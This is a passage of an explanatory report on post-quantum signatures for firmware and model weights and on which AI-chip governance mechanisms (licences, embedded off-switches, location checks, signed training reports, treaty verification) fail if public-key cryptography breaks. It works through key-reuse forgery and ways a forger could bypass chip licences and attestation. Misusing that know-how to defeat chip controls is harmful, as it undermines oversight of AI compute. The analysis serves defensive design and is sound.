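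Hardware security modules for code signing were further along, but in the same July 2025 discussion, Tim Hudson said that none on the market had completed US government validation with the new algorithms. An employee of the manufacturer Crypto4A replied that its module had entered the queue in March 2025 and that the process took about 18 months, so some modules may have passed by now.

Supporting several algorithms can create new weaknesses. Trail of Bits gives the example of web-login software that read the signature algorithm from each login token. Attackers set the algorithm to "none", and some programs accepted tokens without a valid signature. The verifier's own settings should therefore determine which algorithms it accepts. Sigstore now offers only fixed combinations, such as P-384 with SHA-384.

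### Keeping track of one-time keys for firmware

Anyone who signs with LMS or XMSS has to record which one-time keys have been used. This record, called the state, is often just a counter.

A small example shows why a signer must never use a key twice. Anyone can hash a signature's values forward to reach higher digits, and normally only the checksum, which adds up how far each digit is below 15, stops a forger. Suppose a manufacturer signs two messages with the same key:

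| | Message digits | Checksum | Checksum in base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 5, 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 0, 13 |
| Second message | 9, 3 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 1, 2 |
| Lowest digits revealed | 5, 3 | | 0, 2 |
| Forged message | 7, 8 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 0, 15 |

Each digit of the forged message is at least as high as the lowest digit revealed in the same position, so the forger can reach every digit by hashing forward. The forger could not have forged this message from the first signature alone, because the message's second digit would have had to be at least 12.

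If a signer reuses a one-time key, an attacker could keep changing unimportant bytes in malicious firmware until the earlier signatures let them sign every digit of its hash. Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) call forgery after key reuse computationally feasible in *Hash-Based Signatures*, and it doesn't require a quantum computer. If the key that chips use to verify firmware is fused into the hardware, a single reuse could expose a whole generation of chips.

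The signing device must therefore save the new state permanently before it releases a signature. Otherwise, a power cut before the save could make it use the same key again. If someone clones a virtual machine that signs firmware, both copies will also use the same next key. Wiggers and colleagues recommend dedicated hardware with a counter that nobody can turn back.

Backups are difficult for the same reason, but a manufacturer can't do without them, because a firmware key may have to last 20 years and a security module usually lasts five to ten. Wiggers and colleagues discuss several ways to keep signing after a module fails:

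- The manufacturer can divide one tree among several modules. For example, four modules could each hold a quarter of a 32,768-key tree. They share one public key but have separate one-time keys, so they don't need to coordinate.
- It can assign each key to a version number in advance, so that version 12 always uses key 12. If a release fails after signing, the manufacturer has to skip that number.
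- It can prepare spare trees, have the main key sign their roots, and store those signatures together with the seeds that generate the trees. After a disaster, it loads an unused seed into a new module and deletes that seed from the backup. The stored root signature links the new module's signatures to the original public key, even if the main key is lost. This method goes beyond NIST's rules, which don't let private keys leave a module.

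Wiggers and colleagues advise most users to choose SLH-DSA or ML-DSA over LMS and XMSS. LMS and XMSS make sense only where the alternatives are too large or slow and the signer tightly controls the signing environment. A chip maker that signs a few dozen firmware versions in a secure facility can meet these conditions. An AI laboratory that signs builds automatically on rented cloud machines probably can't, and Hayden-IO (2026) says Sigstore should not use LMS.

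SLH-DSA is better than ML-DSA for a key that can't be replaced, if the chip can handle the larger signatures. ML-DSA is better for software whose trusted keys the publisher can update, or where speed and size matter more.

### Preserving older signatures

An old signature is still good evidence after its algorithm is broken if something else proves that the signature existed before the break. A timestamp authority can provide this proof by signing a hash of the old signature together with the current time. But if the authority uses ECDSA, a forger can backdate the timestamp too, so the authority needs a post-quantum algorithm.

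A public log can do the same for many signatures at once. Sigstore's log combines its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root to produce a "checkpoint". Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains that the hashes in such a log would remain secure against a quantum computer, but an attacker with one could forge an elliptic-curve signature on the checkpoint. The attacker could then sign the root of a different tree containing backdated entries.

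Hayden-IO therefore proposes signing each checkpoint with ML-DSA as well. One 3.3-kilobyte signature would protect every entry made so far. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of a billion takes about 30 more hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. Once an attack was known, verifiers would choose a cut-off entry. They would still accept elliptic-curve signatures logged before it but require post-quantum signatures on everything after it.

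Independent "witnesses" also sign checkpoints so that a log can't show different trees to different people. They need post-quantum keys too, and Transparency.dev's test witnesses already use ML-DSA-44. The *tlog checkpoint* specification now recommends ML-DSA-44 for logs as well.

A log checkpoint proves only that an entry existed when the checkpoint was signed. If a log adds its first ML-DSA signature in 2028, that signature can't prove that an entry existed in 2026. If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures in 2027, the log might already contain forgeries by 2028.

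The publisher can also sign an old model again with ML-DSA. The weights stay the same, because the signature is in a separate file. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* recommends a design that lets people add new signed statements without invalidating the original. The publisher should hash its own archived copy, since someone may have altered the one on a download site. It should also keep the old signature and log proof, because a new signature doesn't show when the model first came out.

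If the publisher no longer exists, an archive or model hub could check the old signature while it is still reliable and sign a statement that it was valid. Users would then have to trust the archive or hub.

### An order of work for a laboratory that publishes weights

1. List every signing key, what it signs and which machines trust it. Replace the keys for automatic updates first, because a forged update could reach thousands of machines before anyone noticed.
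2. Sign and log every new release now, even if only elliptic-curve signatures are available. Nobody can create an honest log entry for 2026 in 2030.
3. Create an ML-DSA key in a security module or cloud key service. Sign its public key with the old key and publish it in several places while people can still trust the old signature.
4. Sign each new manifest with both keys. Until the standard tools support ML-DSA, the laboratory can publish the second signature as a separate file, with a small program to check it.
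5. Sign older models again, starting with the most downloaded, and get post-quantum timestamps for their original signatures.
6. Announce a date after which the laboratory's own software will require an ML-DSA signature. Build this rule into the software, so that a forger can't get around it by leaving out the new signature.

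## Which AI governance mechanisms fail if public-key cryptography breaks?

A governance mechanism fails if it relies on an AI chip to check a signed permission or to sign a statement about itself. Most well-known proposals do, including operating licences, remote location checks and signed reports of training runs. Inspections, mechanical seals, power meters and sales records would still work. Post-quantum signatures would restore most of the lost function in the other mechanisms, but only on chips whose permanent start-up code also uses them.

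Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into AI chips to help enforce or verify rules about the chips' use. Interest in them comes largely from US export controls, because the government can forbid a sale but has little control over where a chip goes afterwards. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

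### Licences, limits and signed claims

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The chip could also prove claims about its work, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing the data.

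In the same month, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another US think tank, proposed a similar licence. They also proposed a "fixed set", which lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of chips.

CNAS estimated that hardening existing chips for this purpose would take 18 months to four years and considered physical tampering the main technical challenge. The summary of its report doesn't mention quantum computers.

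Physical attacks are slow because the attacker has to repeat them on every chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) therefore argues that the most important attacks to prevent are those that work cheaply on thousands of chips. Forging signatures is one such attack, because a forger who has recovered a licence issuer's private key can produce a million licences about as easily as one, without touching any of the chips.

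### A chip that needs a fresh licence

In offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request the licence by email and load it by hand. Petrie describes a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

Suppose chip 4071 has used up licence 57. The regulator issues licence 58, a small file containing the chip's number, the licence's number and an allowance of 10¹⁵ clock cycles, enough for about a week at 1.7 GHz. The regulator signs the file, and the chip goes through these steps:

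1. It checks that the licence names chip 4071, so the owner can't use one licence on thousands of chips.
2. It checks that 58 is higher than the number of any licence it has already used.
3. It checks that the allowance is reasonable.
4. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
5. It permanently records the number 58, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, and the chip stops at zero.

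If the regulator signs licences with an elliptic-curve key, someone with a CRQC can compute the private key from the public one. On a superconducting machine, this might take 20 minutes for a 256-bit curve or an hour and a half for P-384. The forger can then license every chip that trusts this regulator, because forged licences pass the chip's signature check just as genuine ones do. The regulator can no longer stop a smuggled chip by withholding its licence.

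Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each licence, in case someone steals one of their keys. If three regulators all use the same elliptic curve, a forger only has to run a quantum computer three times instead of once. It helps much more if the chip requires at least one of the signatures to be post-quantum.

Suppose the regulator signs with ML-DSA-87 instead. The signature grows from 96 bytes to 4,627, which hardly matters for a file that the chip reads once a week. The forger can no longer produce licence 59. But the licence check and the regulator's public key are both in the firmware. If the chip accepts RSA-signed firmware, an attacker who breaks the manufacturer's RSA key can install firmware that doesn't check for a licence.

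| Licence signature | Firmware signature | Does the chip still need the regulator's permission after a break? |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | RSA or elliptic curve | No |
| Elliptic curve | Post-quantum | No, because the chip accepts forged licences |
| Post-quantum | RSA or elliptic curve | No, because the chip accepts forged firmware |
| Post-quantum | Post-quantum | Yes, unless there is a physical attack or a software flaw |

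Petrie thought the H100 probably had the hardware features for such a scheme. But its permanent code checks an RSA signature, so a firmware update can't move it into the last row of the table.

Attestation reports need post-quantum signatures too. Owners could save up licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences. An owner who could forge a chip's attestation reports could fake this proof.

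On chips that can check post-quantum firmware signatures, the regulator can use licences to enforce the switch to a new public key. Each chip needs a new licence about once a week, and the regulator can refuse to issue one until the owner installs firmware with the new key. The switch has to happen before the old cryptography is broken, because an owner who can get forged licences no longer needs the regulator's.

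LMS is a poor choice for the licences because a million chips with weekly licences need 52 million signatures a year, far more than the 32,768 that one of Caliptra's LMS keys allows.

Petrie's list of possible attacks includes the theft of the regulator's or manufacturer's key, but not a break in the signature algorithm.

### Thousands of locks that share a key

A later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), does consider quantum computers. It replaces the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit controls an essential task, such as routing data, and stops that task when the circuit's allowance runs out. It also generates a random number that its next licence must contain, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would occupy roughly 0.5% of an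 H100.

This makes physical tampering very hard, because an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic next to them. But it doesn't protect against forged signatures if all the circuits trust the same key. In the main design, each circuit checks an ECDSA signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired in permanently. Anyone who recovers the matching private key can forge signatures that all 10,000 circuits will accept, and nobody can replace the public key.

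Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from a single stolen key. But at an hour and a half per key, one quantum computer could break the keys for 100 batches in less than a week.

Petrie's answer to quantum computers is to mix in circuits that work differently:

- **Post-quantum signatures.** These are the simplest substitute, but they need larger circuits. Adams Bridge, the hardware for ML-DSA and ML-KEM in Caliptra, has about 1.17 million gates, compared with 9,000 for a compact ECDSA circuit. Ten thousand copies would use more than half as many transistors as a whole H100, while 300 copies would need less than 2%. A circuit that only verifies hash-based signatures could be much smaller.
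- **Symmetric keys.** Each circuit shares a random 256-bit key with the licence issuer and uses AES-256 to check licences. For a million chips with 10,000 such circuits each, the issuer would have to store 10 billion keys. They would fit on one 320-gigabyte drive, and anyone who copied it could license every chip.
- **No cryptography.** Each circuit stores 10,000 secret random bits, and a monthly licence has to contain 50 of them, which the circuit chooses. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay per guess, trying every combination would take about a year.

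If a chip used all of these, someone who could forge ECDSA signatures would get past only some of the circuits. The others would keep blocking essential parts of the chip, so the off-switch would be weaker but would still work.

### A sealed box with a computable key

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious mechanism, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). In this design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which can monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, enforce rules about the chip's use, and sign claims about what the chip has done. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the hardware wipes the private signing key.

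Wiping the private key when someone drills into the enclosure prevents them from stealing it, but a quantum computer can calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public key without anyone opening the enclosure. The guarantee processor would still enforce its existing rules, but outsiders could no longer distinguish its claims from forged ones.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want these processors to support verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. Claims about future behaviour also depend on the firmware signature. For example, a promise that a chip will never join a very large training run is worth little if someone can forge a firmware update that removes the restriction. ML-DSA could protect the signed claims, and permanent code that checks a hash-based signature could protect the firmware.

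Some protection doesn't depend on signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an open-source processor design that outsiders could compare with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The scans would still reveal altered circuits if public-key cryptography broke, but they wouldn't show whether someone had replaced the firmware.

Under the same proposal, the guarantee processor might encrypt the data that chips exchange. This encryption would need to use ML-KEM. Otherwise, someone who recorded the traffic could later decrypt the data that the scheme is supposed to keep private.

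### Where is the chip?

Location verification is meant to detect when a chip has left the area where its owner may use it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means whatever replied is at most 200 kilometres away.

The signature shows which chip replied. If someone can forge it, the server can still verify that some device nearby answered, but not that it was the right one. Breaking one chip's key undermines location checks for that chip, while breaking a key in the manufacturer's certificate chain undermines them for every chip whose certificate depends on it.

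ML-DSA can replace the old signature, although its signing time varies. Every extra 100 microseconds before the reply adds about 10 kilometres to the distance the server has to allow for. To avoid this, the server can time a short reply, and the chip can sign a record of the exchange afterwards. In any case, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

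NVIDIA already has software for this, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use it. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025.

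The software estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also checks that the GPU is genuine, using measurements that the GPU signs under NVIDIA's root of trust. NVIDIA doesn't name the signature algorithm, but it is probably ECDSA on P-384, as in the company's other attestation. These checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check chips after delivery, which would still be useful if public-key cryptography broke.

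According to Faisal, the US Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or regular stock checks for exports of advanced AI chips. The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed the day before. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement".

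In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

How much a break in public-key cryptography would weaken the bill depends on which form of tracking the Commerce Department chooses. According to Newsroom America, the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The company attestations are presumably written statements, which don't depend on a chip's signature. Location signals do depend on one, so they would need post-quantum signatures to remain reliable after a break.

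### Reports of training runs

A law could require developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 30,000 H100s would take about three months to reach that threshold. CNAS suggests that chips could make such reports credible. For example, each chip might sign a count of its own operations, and the regulator would add up the counts.

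If someone can forge these signatures, the regulator can no longer rely on the total or on any claim about which data the developer used. To forge every report, an attacker would need all 30,000 device keys or just one key in the manufacturer's certificate chain.

Switching to ML-DSA would make new signatures secure again, but training reports also have to remain convincing for years. A court might need a 2027 training report in 2035, whereas a location check is out of date within days. The regulator could rely on its own archived copy of the report, but it would need a post-quantum timestamp to convince anyone else, as with old model signatures.

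### Mechanisms that don't need signatures

Limits on connections between chips survive if the manufacturer builds them into the wiring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect. If chips authenticate each other with certificates, or read the limit from signed firmware, someone who can forge signatures can enlarge the group. But forged signatures can't add fast links to a chip that is wired to connect to only seven others.

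*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel with FlexHEG. The paper's argument is about near-term risk, but the case for a hard-wired fixed set is stronger than that, because a break in public-key cryptography that defeats the licences would leave the wiring unchanged.

**Inspections.** Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a large site's inventory list are missing, a random sample of 300 from the list has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the list has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Inspectors should identify the chips by physical marks or with their own measuring equipment, because using certificates would make the inspection depend on signatures again. GPUs of the same model also differ slightly in their internal delays, which could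 be used to tell them apart.

A seal can show whether someone opened a server between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used metal seals with random scratches on the inside. It photographs the scratches before using each seal and compares them when the seal comes back. Electronic seals that report remotely usually need cryptographic keys, so they can have the same weakness as the chips. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips sufficient in some cases if inspectors can visit occasionally.

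**Power and network monitoring.** An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 30,000 of them use about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. A power meter would reveal a site running far more chips than its owner had declared, but it wouldn't show what the chips were computing. Network meters can show heavy traffic between sites, which might mean the sites are training a model together. Both kinds of meter would still work if public-key cryptography broke, as long as inspectors read them in person. If a meter sent its readings over the internet with an ECDSA signature, someone could forge them.

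A manufacturer's sales records show how many chips it sold and to whom, and a forged signature doesn't change them. But the records usually end with the first buyer, and smuggling happens after that. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms would need ownership tracking and some inspections even if the cryptography worked.

The table assumes that the signatures use RSA or elliptic curves unless it says otherwise.

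| Mechanism | What it relies on | Keys a forger needs | After a break | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline or operating licence | Issuer's and manufacturer's signatures | Either one | Fails | Post-quantum signatures on licences and firmware |
| Off-switch with one type of circuit | Issuer's ECDSA signature | One per batch of chips | Fails | New chips with other types of circuit |
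| Off-switch with mixed circuits | ECDSA, post-quantum signatures and stored secrets | One per batch, for the ECDSA circuits only | Weakens | Nothing, if enough other circuits remain |
| FlexHEG rules | Firmware signature | One | Fails | Hash-based signature check in permanent code |
| FlexHEG claims | Device key and its certificates | One per device, or one in the certificate chain | Fails | ML-DSA identity |
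| Location signals | Device key and its certificates | One per device, or one in the certificate chain | Fails | ML-DSA identity or site visits |
| Training-run reports | Device keys and their certificates | Many device keys, or one in the certificate chain | Fails | ML-DSA identity and post-quantum timestamps |
| Interconnect limit in firmware | Firmware signature or chip certificates | One | Fails | Post-quantum signatures or fixed wiring |
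| Interconnect limit in wiring | Chip design | None | Survives | – |
| Inspections and mechanical seals | Access to the site | None | Survives | – |
| Power and network meters, read in person | Access to the meters | None | Survives | – |
| Power and network meters, read remotely | Meter's signature | One per meter | Weakens | Post-quantum signatures or readings in person |
| Sales records | Honest and complete bookkeeping | None | Survives | – |

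## What if a state can break the cryptography and hides it?

A state that could secretly forge signatures could cheat on an AI agreement that relied only on signed chip reports. The agreement would be much safer if the parties used hash-based signatures and also collected evidence that doesn't depend on signatures, such as the results of inspections.

A state could build a quantum computer in secret, but it would be hard to hide for many years because building one takes scarce specialists and unusual equipment. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers would be much easier to hide. Even if neither exists, a state that suspects its rival of having either may stop believing honest reports.

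### How long such secrets have lasted

A state that can break its rivals' cryptography has a strong reason to keep quiet, because the rivals would change their algorithms if they knew. Cryptographic secrets have often lasted for decades:

| Secret | Began | Became public | Others found it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, Britain's reading of German wartime messages | 1940 | 1974 | – |
| GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography | 1970–1974 | 1997 | 1976–1977 |
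| Differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers known to IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 1994 | 1990 |
| CIA and West German ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines | 1970 | 2020 | – |

By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of Ultra. To protect the secret, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane to "discover" a convoy they had already located from decrypted messages. The Germans investigated several times and concluded that their Enigma machines were safe.

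The NSA also kept a commercial deal quiet for years. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2025), the NSA paid the company RSA $10 million to make the default random-number generator in RSA's software Dual EC, which is now widely believed to contain an NSA backdoor.

But keeping a discovery secret doesn't stop other people from making it. Academics reinvented GCHQ's public-key methods within a few years, although the agency's own work stayed secret for more than two decades.

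### Signs of a hidden quantum computer

The secrets in the table mostly required clever people and modest equipment. Building a quantum computer would be more like the Manhattan Project, which employed over 100,000 people and had Soviet spies inside it.

Few people know how to build large error-corrected quantum computers, and their colleagues would notice if dozens of them changed jobs and stopped attending conferences.

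**Suppliers.** Superconducting chips need special refrigerators that only a handful of companies make. The refrigerators use helium-3, a rare gas that comes mainly from tritium made for nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed state might have its own supply. Neutral-atom machines use lasers, optics and vacuum chambers, which laboratories also buy for many other purposes.

**Publications.** In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Scientists working on quantum attacks have so far kept publishing. In 2026, researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities published work on attacking elliptic curves (Ivezic, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, 2026).

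Smaller quantum computers are easier to hide. One with 12,000 atoms might fit in an ordinary laboratory building, while one with half a million superconducting qubits would take a large facility and a chip factory. But smaller machines are easier for companies to build too, which shortens the time a state could stay ahead.

In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson writes that experts he trusts expect a machine able to break deployed cryptography around 2029. The companies building such machines don't plan to slow down. They argue that it is better for mostly American firms to build one openly before Chinese or Russian intelligence builds one in secret. Aaronson asks whether this argument is suspiciously convenient for the companies.

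A state that follows public research closely and hides only the last few steps is therefore more plausible than one that is secretly a decade ahead. These signs would not reveal a mathematical attack, because it could fit in a short document. Anthropic and OpenAI found their undisclosed weaknesses while testing AI models, and Johnson reports that they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

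### Should researchers publish attacks?

Outsiders would find it harder to judge what a state might be able to do if researchers stopped publishing attack estimates. In December 2025, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would stop at some point and might have stopped already. He compared the situation to nuclear physics. Otto Frisch published on fission in February 1939, but in March 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls sent their estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb only through military channels.

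Google tried a compromise in March 2026. Babbush and colleagues published the size of their circuits for attacking a 256-bit elliptic curve but withheld the circuits themselves. They argued that defenders need accurate estimates and attackers shouldn't get a blueprint, especially since replacing the vulnerable cryptography takes far longer than fixing ordinary software. To support their figures, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It works roughly like this:

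1. A public program takes the secret circuit as input and computes its SHA-256 hash, which Google publishes.
2. The program uses the circuit's own bytes to generate about 9,000 random-looking test inputs, so Google couldn't simply choose inputs that the circuit handles well.
3. It runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates.
4. Another program produces a short proof that all these checks passed. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

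A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would have less than one chance in 10³⁹ of passing 9,000 tests. The proof covers only point addition, the step the attack repeats many times, but the resources needed for the whole attack follow from those needed for this step.

The proof could be trusted only if its software was sound. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm used bugs in Google's code to produce a false proof with better numbers than Google's. According to Ivezic, the fake circuit supposedly used no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect its scientific results. The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer* points out that the proof system relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could eventually undermine it too.

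The secret lasted 63 days. Schrottenloher worked out similar circuits from Google's earlier papers. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, admits that the team had expected this, and now thinks researchers should "just publish openly". He gives three reasons why such proofs are a poor way to keep a secret:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find.
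- The proof tells a hostile government whom to threaten for the details.

Many cryptographers already favoured publication. Nadia Heninger told Aaronson that cryptographers had debated this for decades and settled on publishing after a waiting period, often 90 days (Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*). Heninger now belongs to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises researchers on how to disclose a break. Google has also invited other researchers to help agree on disclosure rules.

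Open publication also helps an AI agreement by giving both sides the same information about which signatures are still safe. But disclosure rules for researchers don't bind intelligence agencies.

### An agreement verified by signed reports

Suppose states A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Every AI chip signs a weekly count of its operations, and the two states exchange the counts over an encrypted connection. State A can secretly break both the signatures and the encryption.

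| What A could do | What might expose it |
|---|---|
| Forge reports that hide its own training run | Power use, staff or inspectors contradict the reports |
| Read B's confidential reports | Very little, unless A visibly acts on what it learns |
| Forge a report that B broke the agreement | B's records and an inspection of the accused site |
| Dismiss a genuine report of its own violation as a forgery | Independent evidence of the violation |

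Reading B's reports is the safest choice for A. The reports might reveal where B keeps its chips and what it uses them for, and A could use this information for years without revealing that it can break the cryptography. Forgery is riskier because it creates a false record that someone could compare with the real world.

A state that wants to forge reports may not need a quantum computer. It has physical access to the chips in its own territory and could extract their keys, or it could order a manufacturer under its control to hand over a signing key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

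### When suspicion is enough

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A is cheating and, independently, a 10% chance that A can forge reports. B then receives reports that show no violation. Assume A could produce them only if it is honest (80%) or if it is cheating and can forge reports (2%). B should then still put the chance that A is cheating at about 2.4%, which is 2 divided by 82.

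A thousand more reports wouldn't reduce that figure, because a forger could fake those too. An inspection with a 50% chance of catching a violation would lower it to about 1.2% if it found nothing, and three such inspections would lower it to 0.3%. If rumours raised B's estimate of the chance that A can forge reports from 10% to 50%, the estimated chance of cheating would rise to 11%, even though A had done nothing.

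Such rumours spread quickly in December 2026. On 2 December, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems", but its joint statement that day was more reassuring. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, wrote that this might add to the confusion. According to Johnson, some people online feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

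Soghoian understands that the experts who knew the details had been sworn to secrecy, and notes that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. An AI agreement could face the same problem if the best-informed judge of a signature scheme were one party's intelligence agency. A state could also start a rumour to discredit evidence against it or to justify leaving the agreement.

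### Signatures and commitments both sides can trust

Post-quantum signatures would stop the known quantum attacks, but B might still worry that A had a secret attack on lattice-based signatures. Hash-based signatures would give B less reason to worry. The two states could also each choose a signature algorithm and accept a report only if it carried valid signatures under both. Each side would then need to trust only its own choice, which matters after cases like Dual EC. Both algorithms would have to resist quantum attacks, and the encrypted connection would need a similar pairing of algorithms to keep the reports confidential.

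Diplomats could exchange the chips' public keys in person, so neither side would need to trust the other's certificate authority. With a Merkle tree, a single 32-byte hash on paper can commit to the keys of millions of chips.

The states can also exchange hashes of their records, known as hash commitments. Each week, A gives B a hash of its full training logs and keeps the logs secret. If an inspector later asks for one week's log, A has to produce a file that matches the hash. A can't rewrite the log after learning which week the inspector chose, and B can't invent a different log and claim that A committed to it. But A could still commit to a false log from the start.

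A plain hash can also reveal its contents if they are easy to guess. In November 2026, the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's unreleased lattice paper so that he could later prove he had known it. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Michael DeBono used AI models to guess titles until one matched. A chip count between zero and a million would be even easier to find, because a laptop could try every possibility in about a second. Adding a secret random 256-bit number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

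### Evidence that doesn't share the same weakness

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own. A break in public-key cryptography would affect several of them:

| Layer | If someone can break signatures and encryption |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Fails |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Works if inspectors collect the data in person |
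| Power meters and other sensors | Works if inspectors collect the data in person |
| Whistleblower programmes | Works, but the state might read whistleblowers' messages and identify them |
| Interviews with staff | Works |
| National intelligence | Works, and improves for the side that can break the encryption |

The layers that depend least on cryptography also have weaknesses. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblowing and interviews would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected. The monitoring devices would provide hard evidence, but they still need substantial research.

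The two sides would have to vet those devices together. They could agree on an open design, manufacture more devices than they need, and let each side take apart a random sample. Monitoring devices can be added to existing AI chips, so they are more practical in the near term than a jointly designed AI chip. Both sides would also need a secure place to analyse the data. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard together.

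### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors can check whether a data centre contains the declared chips without trusting any message from those chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to nuclear treaties that allow a limited number of structured inspections, in which inspectors count items such as the warheads on a missile. It also proposes inspecting chip factories to find out how many chips they make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds continuous monitoring of factories and a record of every transfer along the supply chain.

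In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the goal of inspections is to detect large numbers of undeclared or altered chips. Inspectors don't have to find every one, because a few would not be enough for a large training run. Inspections are less effective at showing what a declared chip has been computing, which is why signed reports are attractive.

If the two sides can no longer trust the reports, the remaining option is to switch the chips off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires chips to be powered off whenever available methods can't give enough assurance about how the chips are used. Inspectors, or another approved method, would then confirm that the chips stay off.

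This would be very expensive, so a treaty should specify in advance who decides that a signature scheme has failed and how much evidence they need. Otherwise, a state might be able to shut down its rival's data centres by spreading a convincing rumour.

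## What do governments require, and should AI hardware move sooner?

No government appears to require post-quantum cryptography in AI chips sold to private companies. The strictest rules cover US military and classified systems, where equipment bought from 2027 on must support post-quantum cryptography. Other rules apply to AI chips only when they are sold to certain buyers, such as federal agencies and perhaps their contractors.

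Chipmakers should still build a post-quantum firmware check into the next chip whose design isn't finished. The check costs little at that stage, and they can't add it to the chip's read-only code after manufacture. The case for delaying a nearly finished chip to include it is much weaker.

### The rules and their dates

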